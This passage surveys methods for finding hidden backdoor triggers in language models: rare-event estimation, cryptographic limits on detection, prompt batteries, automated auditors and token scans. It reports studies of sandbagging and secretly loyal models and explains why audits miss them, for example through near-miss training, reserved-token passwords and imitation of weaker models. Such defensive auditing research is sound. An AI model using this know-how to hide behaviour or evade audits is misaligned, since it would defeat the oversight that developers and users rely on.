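Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the narrower problem of estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token when a fixed rule generates random inputs. The true probabilities were much smaller, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method got 2^16 model calls (about 65,000), too few for most of these tokens to appear even once. They checked the estimates against 2^32 random samples (about 4.3 billion).

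One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the rare output more likely, then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to decide which input tokens to favour.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any input that produces the rare token. Its best version records the model's final activations for many random inputs, splits each activation into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real activations yield more than 4 billion artificial ones, and the share of these that would produce the rare token is the estimate of its probability. The method's main weakness is that it assumes the two parts vary independently.

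Importance sampling gave better estimates than the other approach, and both beat plain sampling. But the models had only one, two or four layers, each input token was drawn independently, and the behaviour was outputting a single token. The method also needs an input distribution that gives the trigger a reasonable probability. If all 130,000 tokens are equally likely, a particular pair in a fixed position has a probability of about 6 × 10^-11, which is below that of the rarest events in the study, and a particular five-token tag is far less likely still.

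Importance sampling, like an ordinary search, fails if it never finds an input that works, because it then estimates the probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark and found that this often happened for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Their own method approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so nine stages of 1 in 10 give 1 in a billion. It moves through activations instead of text, and its estimates were less biased. But activation extrapolation scored better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. An auditor may well prefer overestimates, since an underestimate gives false reassurance. All of these tests used the same small models.

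Other recent work handles full answers from larger models but fixes the prompt. Angell and colleagues push the model's activations towards harmful answers, sample from this altered model, then reweight the results. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) alters the model's weights instead, and warns that the estimate becomes very noisy or collapses if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's possible failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and shifts more of the sampling to promising partial answers.

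These three methods reduce the "samples" term in the cost formula but not the number of candidates, which is the main difficulty in finding a hidden trigger. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts.

### A limit from cryptography

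In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a better search would not always eventually succeed, although all of these methods are based on the assumption that it would. Their two main results concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and each applies to a different kind of access to the model.

The black-box result applies to any classifier. A malicious trainer can produce a backdoored version that differs from the original on some inputs, but nobody without a secret key can find even one of them with a realistic amount of computing, even by querying both models freely. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. For any search the auditor could carry out, p is so small that no feasible n gives a realistic chance of finding such an input.

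The white-box result is stronger but applies to far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple designs, a searcher who sees all the weights and the training data still can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The designs are random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices and random graphs, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

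The white-box theorem does not cover today's language models. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) that it requires a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, while a pre-trained model has many layers and its weights don't come from a known distribution. They prove a related result for pre-trained image classifiers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, but only those that have gone through a special obfuscation step, and Choudhary and colleagues consider the cryptography behind it impractical.

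The black-box result is harder to dismiss. If its cryptographic assumption holds, no practical method can certify an arbitrary classifier as free of backdoors from its answers alone. The theorem is stated for classifiers, but nothing obvious would stop a determined builder from using the same idea in a language model. It doesn't explain why nobody solved models 2 and 3, though, because it describes a backdoor that someone designed with cryptography. Backdoors that come from ordinary training on examples tend to leak, as those in the sleeper agents and the warm-up model did. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning the training data would usually fall short of their white-box standard, because existing statistical tests can pick up its traces.

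## Trying large sets of written prompts

An auditor who can only send text to a model and read its replies often has no way to search for triggers except a prompt battery. The auditor writes or generates many prompts, sends them all, and looks for replies that seem unusual for that model. This doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals, but the auditor needs some idea of what to vary in the prompts.

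### Building, running and scoring a battery

Most batteries vary the topic of the request, who the user claims to be, the date, the language and the format. The same words can go in the system prompt or in the user's message, and a request can come at the start of a conversation or after several turns. Testing every combination quickly takes a lot of compute. With 50 topics, 10 personas, 10 dates, 8 languages, 6 formats and 2 roles, the full set has 480,000 prompts.

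An auditor needs about 500 prompts to cover every pair of options at least once. That smaller set would catch a sleeper agent that writes insecure code in 2024, because its trigger combines one topic with one date. However, the set would include only about a tenth of the possible combinations of topic, persona and date, so it would usually miss a trigger that needs all three.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* used a small battery of prompts that varied one detail at a time. Every prompt asked for a Python function that checks a login. The text before the request gave the year or the time, or was just "Hello." or "bananas", and appeared in either the system or the user role. Several of these changes altered the code that model 1 wrote, but none was the planted trigger.

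The auditor should run each prompt in a fresh conversation, so that one test doesn't affect the next, and should run the same prompts on the base model or a sibling model if one is available. If the auditor knows the payload, scoring can be as simple as searching for a string. Otherwise, auditors usually use a judge, a language model that reads each answer with instructions about what counts as suspicious.

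Judges make mistakes, and they can fail most often on the harmful answers they are meant to catch. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to secretly favour a politician and then tested whether audits would detect it. One judge flagged 106 answers, but a manual check confirmed only 71. Another sometimes returned no score because of its own content rules. This affected under 1% of turns, but 83% of the scores still missing after retries came from conversations designed to trigger the backdoor.

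Another model can write the prompts and adapt them to the replies. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a short seed instruction describing what to look for. It plays the user over several turns, then has a judge score the transcript on qualities such as "concerning". An investigator agent has more freedom because it chooses its own questions and tools. It then reports its best guess about what is hidden in the model.

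### Four premises

The argument that a battery will find a backdoor needs four premises:

1. The trigger resembles something the auditor, or the auditor's prompt-writing model, would write.
2. The prompts vary enough to include it.
3. The payload shows in a single response.
4. The detector recognises the payload.

If each of the four premises had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. Each premise has failed in at least one experiment.

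Some triggers are strings or formatting that an auditor is unlikely to try in a test prompt. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, Cedar and Oak, that do badly on tests unless the input contains a password. Sandbagging means hiding one's ability, so in these models the password is the trigger and full ability is the payload. Cedar's password is a string of reserved tokens placed before the system prompt. Reserved tokens are vocabulary entries that the original model's training never used. Oak's password is an indentation of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the description of its tools.

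A large set of prompts can also be too uniform. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and ran Petri on them with 106 default seed instructions. An investigator agent that could read summaries of Petri's most suspicious transcripts identified the hidden behaviour in 30.9% of runs. The same agent identified it in 35.5% of runs when it had only a chat interface. They attribute the lower rate to the seeds, most of which set up high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. They also found that agents with the summaries asked the model fewer questions of their own and instead followed Petri's leads, such as self-preservation.

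Some payloads don't show in any single response. In one of the 14 behaviours, the model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, but each answer on its own looks like that of a cheerful assistant. Another model gives only positive feedback to users who say they are Anthropic researchers, and its praise looks normal unless someone also submits the same work under a different identity.

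Detectors can misinterpret a payload even when it is plainly visible. Petri's summaries described the escalating enthusiasm directly, but the investigator agents mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Cedar was even harder to detect because its builders had trained it to imitate a real model that was smaller and weaker. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered 8 instead of 11, and its reasoning was laid out much like that model's own wrong answer. The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and concluded that it was the only one of the five models they had examined that was fit to deploy.

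### A thousand prompts from one model

A language model asked to write 1,000 test prompts tends to repeat the same topics and polite phrasing, and to cover only a few kinds of backdoor.

A standard formula for clustered samples gives a rough idea of how many independent tries such a battery is worth:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number that share each idea, and ρ is the correlation between the results of prompts that share an idea. This correlation is 0 if those prompts succeed or fail independently and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For 1,000 prompts built on 20 ideas, m is 50. The battery is then equivalent to about 39 independent prompts if ρ is 0.5, and to only about 170 even if ρ is 0.1. Statisticians designed the formula for estimating averages, so it is only approximate here. Nobody can measure ρ for a backdoor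 that has not fired.

The results from Sheshadri and colleagues show the same clustering among whole investigations. Their chat-only agent succeeded in about a third of all runs, but it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs on one model that was sceptical about AI regulation. Running that agent again would mostly produce the same successes and failures.

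Changing the source of the prompts had a larger effect. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs. But in 41 runs it identified a habit of deferring to users who are wrong, which the chat-only agent identified in 17. Splitting the budget between the two methods would give an auditor a better chance of catching both behaviours than using either method alone.

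Asking one model to reword its prompts, or sampling from it more randomly, mostly changes their wording. It helps more to add prompts from real user logs, from people in different fields, from a second model with different tendencies, and from templates that a program fills in. A program will produce grids, bare numbers and broken markup that a model asked for "diverse test questions" would probably leave out.

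### Automated probing of the Jane Street models

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that an automated assistant, told to flag any suspicious answers from the three large models, found nothing of interest. The paper doesn't give the number or topics of the prompts the assistant sent, so we can't use the failure to put an upper limit on the hit rate. A bare Game of Life board would have triggered model 1's backdoor, so the assistant either never sent one or didn't recognise the answer as suspicious.

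Their detector also had a problem, because Jane Street hadn't specified the payloads. When other methods later produced encyclopaedic text in Hebrew, Korean and German, the entrants couldn't decide whether it counted as anomalous. They write that they had no principled way to tell a backdoor from a quirk of the model or a side effect of their own methods. An automated assistant told to report "suspicious" answers has the same difficulty and less context.

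In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a long list of prompts written by a language model produced odd behaviour but no trigger. When prompted with "banana", Model 3 repeated the word over and over. The models also claimed to be ChatGPT or Claude, or switched to German without warning. Some of this behaviour also appears in the base DeepSeek-V3. The author found language models useful but warns that their biases affect the prompts they write.

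### An audit for a secret loyalty

The Jane Street entrants all had roughly the same information about the backdoors. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew, so their experiment is a better test of what an auditor needs to know for a prompt battery to work.

They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage when a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician. Otherwise the models were supposed to behave as ordinary assistants. The 60,237 training conversations included many near misses, in which the user was not extreme or supported a different politician, and the model refused.

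On new conversations written by a different language model, the backdoor fired in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it. It fired in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme intent and at most 1% of those about another politician.

The audit used two approaches. In the first, the auditor tried five fixed techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of a hidden "scratchpad", dropping the chat format, and letting the model write the user's next message. Each technique had 10 prompts, and the auditor sampled three responses to each prompt. In the second approach, Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. The table gives results for the three main models.

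| Level | What the auditor was told | Success of the fixed techniques | Petri |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Backdoor never fired |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | Backdoor never fired |
| 3 | As in level 2, plus the situation that fires the backdoor | 0% | Backdoor never fired |
| 4 | As in level 2, plus the politician's name | 3.3% to 6.0% | Scores close to those of the original models |
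| 5 | Both the situation and the name | 4.7% to 16.7% | Backdoor fired in 40% to 50% of conversations |

The zeros for the fixed techniques are weaker evidence than they look. Three samples of one prompt are not independent, so 30 misses may be little more informative than 10. The 95% upper limit on the hit rate is about 10% after 30 independent misses, but about 26% after 10. The techniques also mostly ask a model to describe its own loyalty, instead of putting it in a situation where the loyalty would show. Lamerton and Roger trained their models on examples of the behaviour, so the models may have been unable to describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents about their hidden behaviour confessed to it more readily than models trained on demonstrations.

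In level 3, the most informative, Petri was told to play a user with extreme intentions who wanted to help someone. It still had to guess whom, and it never triggered the backdoor in 20 conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible situation with every plausible beneficiary, but call a brute-force version computationally prohibitive. With 50 situations, 200 politicians and 20 conversations per combination, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations.

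Lamerton and Roger also trained 7-billion-parameter models on data in which ordinary conversations heavily outnumbered the poisoned ones. One of these models showed the hidden behavior in 61.5% of the conversations built to test it but in none of Petri's 20, although Petri had been given the full trigger, both the situation and the name. Petri apparently wrote the angry supporter differently from the training data. An auditor with the right hypothesis can therefore still write prompts that very rarely trigger the behavior.

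The level 5 results also need a control. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no backdoor, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of Petri's conversations, compared with 40% for the backdoored version. Small models often go along with extreme requests no matter who benefits. To check that the 7-billion-parameter model favoured one specific politician, Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit with four other names. The fixed techniques succeeded 18% of the time with the right name and 4% to 8% of the time with the others. Three of Petri's four scores also distinguished the right name from the others.

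### Comparing prompts with other kinds of access

Two other audits compared prompting with more powerful access. In one, auditors tried to identify which models were hiding their ability, and in the other, they tried to find out what objective a model had. Neither audit tested trigger recovery directly, but both show how far auditors got by prompting.

In the sandbagging audit by Taylor and colleagues, a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to identify which ones underperformed on purpose. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models, so it mostly read transcripts and tried different prompts. It added worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for surprising jumps in test scores. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could train the models.

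| Model | What it was | Belief that it was sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small public model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Its percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers. Still, prompting misled the team badly. Cedar improved less under the various prompts than some harmless models did, and apparently random text sometimes raised a harmless model's score. Yew was the team's own trusted reference model with added layers that did nothing, yet the team still found it suspicious.

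Training on a single correct answer worked much better. For each test, the team took one solution from a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and measured the change. This restored Cedar's hidden ability even though nobody knew the password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test, but a later run raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Harmless models sometimes improved too (Baobab gained 10 points on a science test), so the method is more useful for removing sandbagging than for proving that a model was doing it.

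Training also requires a correct example of the hidden behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown payload doesn't have. Training Oak on other tasks barely improved its performance on the task it sandbagged. Even a successful training run doesn't reveal the password, so an investigator couldn't determine from it whether anyone had used the password.

In Anthropic's March 2025 audit, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are programs that score answers during training, and the model had learned from invented documents that they have 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. The three teams that had the model and its training data identified the objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

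Only one team is being compared with three, and the teams differed in size and background. The three successful teams also had a large advantage, because the training data described the biases in plain English. They succeeded by finding those documents, though some questioned the model aggressively along the way. The result supports the claim that access to training data helps a great deal, but it is little evidence of how much the fourth team could have found with a better prompt battery.

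Lamerton and Roger also had more success searching the training data than trying prompts. They asked a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning randomly chosen training conversations were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned.

### When batteries work

Defenders of batteries can reply that most of these failures involve narrow triggers or payloads designed to look normal. Many hidden behaviours are broader. In the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, the chat-only agent reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because the models showed these habits in ordinary answers even though they had learned not to admit to them.

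The same study gives the best evidence that variety matters. Sheshadri and colleagues let the agent sample from a model in three ways: writing the start of the model's answer, having the model write the user's message, and having it continue plain text. On their own, these did no better than ordinary chat. When the researchers added a second model that wrote many varied inputs for each technique and ran them all automatically, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, higher than with any tool for examining the model's internals. This helped partly because agents often neglect the tools they have. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available without the second model, the agent never used it.

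One of these tools, which makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, came close to recovering a trigger. The chat-only agent rarely noticed the model that praised Anthropic researchers. With the tool, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The suspect model itself supplied the candidate triggers, so the auditor did not need to think of the trigger first.

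These success rates probably overstate how well the methods work. The agent could submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the behaviour. The gains were also concentrated in models trained on documents about their behaviour. On the hardest group of models, which were trained on demonstrations and then penalised for confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

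A prompt battery is much more effective when the auditor knows the payload, because they can scan any number of answers for it with few false alarms. Knowing the payload also helps the auditor choose what to ask, as the golden ratio did for the warm-up model.

A battery can also hit a trigger by luck if the trigger has spread as widely as it did in the warm-up model, where a few dozen maths questions had a good chance of firing it. An attacker can reduce this spread by training on near misses. Lamerton and Roger trained one 7-billion-parameter model without near misses, and it encouraged extreme action in 39% of conversations where the user wanted to harm the chosen politician and in 19% of those about other politicians. The model of the same size trained with near misses did so in 0 of 100 conversations about other politicians.

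However, leakage only helps an auditor whose prompts come close to the trigger. The leaky model showed its hidden behavior in just 5% of conversations without extreme views. At the first three levels of knowledge, the fixed techniques failed on it every time, as they had on the other models.

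## Scanning the vocabulary token by token

A token scan tests every token in the vocabulary, including strings that nobody would think to put in a prompt battery, so the auditor knows exactly what was covered. It works well when a single token activates the backdoor and the auditor knows what the payload looks like. It fails when the trigger requires several tokens, and it also falsely flags many ordinary tokens.

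### Running a scan

1. Choose a fixed context, such as ten ordinary questions in the model's usual chat format, and a position within it.
2. Insert one token at that position and run the model.
3. Record a score for how much the token changed the model's behaviour.
4. Repeat this for every token and rank the tokens by score.
5. Put the top tokens into new prompts, sample full answers and look for a payload.

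The second step is hard for an auditor who can only send text, because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, never produces some of the tokens in its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find these unreachable tokens by converting each token to text and back, then checking whether the same token returns. Other tokens contain only part of a character. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes excluding about 2% of a 130,000-token vocabulary, or some 2,600 tokens, because they did not decode well on their own. An auditor loses little by skipping them if the attacker also has to send text, but an attacker who can feed token numbers directly into the model could use any of them.

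A token's effect also depends on whether it goes before the question, after it or in the system prompt, so each position needs its own scan.

### Choosing a score

An auditor who suspects a particular payload y can measure how much each token t raises its probability:

score(t) = log P(y | x with t) − log P(y | x)

Here x is the context, and the auditor averages the score over several contexts. The score is the drop in the model's loss on the payload, and it can detect effects that never appear in the sampled text. Suppose a token raises the probability of "one point six" from one in a billion to one in a thousand. A handful of sampled answers would almost certainly look normal, but the score would be 13.8, which is very large.

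*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes how to score a candidate trigger string for a classifier. The score is the average loss on the label the attacker wants, computed after adding the string to clean inputs whose correct label is different. The methods it describes use gradients to lower this loss, whereas a token scan computes it for each token.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the payload appears. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a gradient search on the warm-up model found that the single token "_PI" had a loss of only 0.202 on the first nine words of the golden ratio, yet it did not make the model write them. If that loss is an average over nine tokens, the total is about 1.8. If nearly all of it fell on the first token, the model would begin with "one" only 16% of the time, even though every later word would be almost certain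 after that. The two-token string "(pi extraordinarily" had a loss of 0.041 and did make the model write the words. Under the same assumptions, the model would begin with "one" 69% of the time.

Without a suspected payload, the auditor can compare the suspect model with its base model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities:

D(t) = Σ P_s(v | x_t) × log( P_s(v | x_t) / P_b(v | x_t) )

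The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, x_t is the context with t inserted, and P_s and P_b are the probabilities from the suspect and base models. D is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If the probability of "one" as the next token is 0.5 in the suspect model and 0.001 in the base model, and all other tokens keep their relative shares, D is about 2.8. Swapping the two models in the formula gives about 0.7. The original order is better for finding payloads because it gives more weight to tokens that have become likely in the suspect model.

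Computing this score exactly requires the full list of probabilities from both models, so an API that returns only the few most likely tokens allows only an approximation. The score also covers only the next token. Insecure code may begin with the same import statement as secure code, so the divergence at that token could be close to zero. Measuring several tokens into the answer helps, but takes more computation.

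A third score is the distance between the two models' activations for the same input, ‖h_s(x_t) − h_b(x_t)‖, at a chosen layer and position. It can reveal a trigger before any unusual word appears. But fine-tuning shifts activations on every input, so the distance for one token is hard to interpret without knowing the typical distance. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* compared the large models' activations layer by layer on a few prompts and could conclude only that models 1 and 2 were perhaps more alike than either was to model 3.

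### Triggers that one token cannot fire

Model 1's trigger is a Game of Life board made of "O" and ".". Neither character is a trigger alone, because a single character gives the model no grid to advance. The vocabulary contains tokens such as ".O", so a small board may take only a few tokens, but a scan that inserts one token at a time never builds the board.

Even an auditor who inserted whole boards could miss this trigger because of the context around them. Most scans attach candidates to ordinary questions, and the words "Solve this:" seemed to be enough to stop model 1 from playing the game. An empty context would suit this backdoor but miss a sleeper agent that writes insecure code only when a 2024 date comes with a coding request, so an auditor would need more than one context to find both.

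Roles and punctuation can matter just as much. In the login prompts from *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the system prompt "Current year: 2025." made model 1 compare plain-text passwords instead of hashed ones. The same words in the user's message had no such effect, and neither did the system prompt without its colon. A scan would have found this false trigger only if it put the text in the system prompt.

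One way to extend a scan is to keep the 100 best tokens, try every possible second token after each, keep the best 100 pairs, and continue. Building a nine-token string this way takes about 104 million prompts, while trying every nine-token string would take about 10^46. This search works only if part of the trigger raises the score. If the backdoor responds only to the complete trigger, the first round ranks tokens by noise and probably discards the right ones.

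### The divergence scan of the warm-up model

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* ran a divergence scan on the Jane Street warm-up model. It compared the model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, picked the tokens with the highest KL divergence and used them as prompt seeds. It then built candidate strings of several tokens from these seeds, following the motif-discovery step in the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues. None of the candidates produced interesting behaviour.

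The scan may have failed because few single tokens could fire the backdoor. Although general mentions of pi often fired it, "_PI" alone did not in the later gradient search. The write-up doesn't list the top tokens, so we can't tell whether any related to pi were among them. Fine-tuning had probably also changed the model in ways unrelated to the trigger, and a divergence score would count those changes too. For example, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another entrant noticed that the warm-up model spelled out digits more often than its base model did.

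The second stage also had a weakness, because the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues works from training data that a model leaks, and nobody has shown that the warm-up model leaks any of its poisoned examples.

The same two entrants had more success when they compared the models' next-token probabilities. Starting from an empty prompt, they repeatedly chose the tokens whose probability was highest in the warm-up model relative to its base. After about 100 tokens, several of these texts contained the golden ratio, which was the payload, but they did not reveal the trigger.

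### A nine-token Latin trigger

Gaperon-8B, an English and French model, shows in detail how a model can process a trigger of several tokens. Its developers planted harmless backdoors in it during pretraining. One makes the model continue an English text in French after a three-word Latin phrase, which takes up nine tokens. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the phrase as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat".

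Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tested the three-word phrase in all six word orders. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four others worked between 96.2% and 96.6% of the time, and complete reversal still worked 69.8% of the time. But when they shuffled the phrase's nine tokens across word boundaries, none of the 128 attention heads (the units that carry information between positions) in the layers that normally assemble the trigger had any real effect on the output. They propose that early layers first put each word together from its tokens, which must be in order, and then add up the three words in almost any order.

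This tolerance barely helps a search. Even if an auditor knew that the trigger was three words from a list of 50,000, ignoring word order would still leave about 2 × 10^13 sets of three. Testing them all would take about 660 years at 1,000 prompts a second.

The same study also found a problem with activation scores. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations at each layer to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. However, they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, including roughly layers 17 to 26 of 32, and as French again only at the very end. Corrupting the activation at the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the trigger's signal was present throughout. An auditor who scored inputs by how French their middle-layer activations looked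 would therefore have missed the real trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's normal French direction, meaning it has no component in that direction. This explanation is less certain than the probes' failure. The researchers report that the French direction is poorly defined at layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, and they rely mainly on the corruption experiments for evidence.

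Other activation detectors can find the signal. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. At layer 15, one feature separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text with an F1 score of 0.946, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But the researchers had two advantages that an auditor looking for an unknown trigger lacks. They chose the features using prompts that contained the known trigger, and about 0.02% of the autoencoder's training examples also contained it.

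They also found that good detectors often had no control over the behaviour. Removing features from the attention or MLP outputs rarely stopped the French. Removing features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, worked better, and switching one on at layer 15 caused up to 95% of untriggered prompts to continue in French. An auditor might therefore scan features instead of tokens, turning each one on and looking for a payload. Nobody has shown that this works as a search, and any bilingual model probably has features that produce French even if it has no backdoor.

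For this trigger, the simpler score from the model's output would probably work better than a language probe. The last layer's MLP accounts for about 63% of the switch to French, and by then the next-token probabilities have changed visibly. But no output score helps until the search puts all three words into the same prompt.

### Chance results among 130,000 tokens

In a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, some will have extreme scores by chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that an ordinary token scores more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 3.2 × 10^-5. That gives about four false positives, which an auditor can check in a few minutes.

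Real scores often have heavier tails. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom is a standard model for data with frequent extreme values. If the scores follow this distribution, rescaled to have the same standard deviation, the same threshold gives about 230 false flags.

| Distribution of ordinary scores | False flags above 4 standard deviations | Above 4.94 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 4 | 0.05 |
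| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 230 | 90 |

The stricter threshold in the last column follows a textbook correction that keeps the chance of any false flag at about 5%, but only if the scores are normally distributed. Repeated scans produce more false flags. Scanning three contexts at 30 layers gives 90 lists of scores, and about four false flags per list make about 370 in total.

A better approach is to check whether a token's score is unusual for that token. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports a correlation of 0.78 between the weight-based token scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, so a high raw score mostly reflected the base model. Comparing each token with its own scores in several clean fine-tunes removed this shared pattern, and the method recovered nothing without that step.

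The same correction should help a scan that runs the model, but it needs enough clean models. With five, the estimate of each token's usual spread is very rough. Even if the scores are normally distributed, about 1,400 of 130,000 ordinary tokens would score more than four estimated standard deviations above their own averages. An auditor with so few clean models should use the ranking and ignore the threshold, or pool the spread estimates across tokens.

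Retesting flagged tokens in new contexts removes most of the flags caused by chance. Most language models also have some tokens that behave oddly in every context, and these stay flagged.

### Under-trained tokens

Developers usually build a tokenizer on one body of text and train the model on another, so some tokens in the vocabulary hardly ever appear in training. Researchers call these under-trained or "glitch" tokens. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which can make some clean models produce garbled or unrelated text.

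Land and Bartolo looked for these tokens in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters or leaves the model. Training often shrinks the input embedding of a token that never appears, so an unusually small one suggests an under-trained token. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, they looked for tokens whose embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction as those of known unused tokens. They then tested the most suspicious 2% with repetitive prompts that make a model very likely to output a normal token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%.

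They typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary, which would be 130 to 1,300 tokens in a vocabulary of 130,000. Llama 3 8B had 556 confirmed tokens, and Qwen1.5 32B, an older relative of the warm-up model's base, had 2,450. In most models the embedding scores had two peaks, one near zero, so a threshold that assumes a single normal distribution would be wrong.

These tokens also affect activation scores. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which they caused marked deviations in attention patterns and in the middle layers, both places an auditor might look for a backdoor.

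A fixed list of known glitch tokens is not enough to filter them out, because models with the same tokenizer can have different glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the Llama 2 models share a tokenizer but had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, a similarity of about 34%. Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 in GPT-2 Medium and 200 in GPT-J 6B, which uses the same tokenizer. The auditor therefore has to test the suspect model's own base model. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that changes how text is split into tokens but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

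Comparing the suspect model with its base should cancel much of the odd behavior caused by under-trained tokens, because both models have nearly the same ones. Some harmless differences may remain. A model's response to a token it has barely seen is probably unstable, so even harmless fine-tuning could change it a lot.

Under-trained tokens make good triggers because ordinary users almost never type them, so deleting them all from the scan would be a mistake. The password for the sandbagging model Cedar, for example, was made of reserved tokens. It is safer to rank the under-trained tokens separately and compare them only with each other.

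### When the auditor knows the behaviour

The best evidence for token scans comes from *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model stop refusing requests, answer in a negative tone, attack a named person or label harmful messages as safe. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

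One token look-up tested about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary plus the planted trigger. It inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked them by attack success rate, the share of prompts on which the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

| Model and payload | Result for the planted trigger |
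| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals switched off | First, with 97% success, though the median for other candidates was 53% |
| OLMo-3-7B, refusals switched off | First, with 87% success |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful messages labelled safe | First, but 97% of random candidates also changed the label |
| OLMo-3-7B, harmful messages labelled safe | 23rd |
| Qwen3-4B, refusals switched off | 345th |

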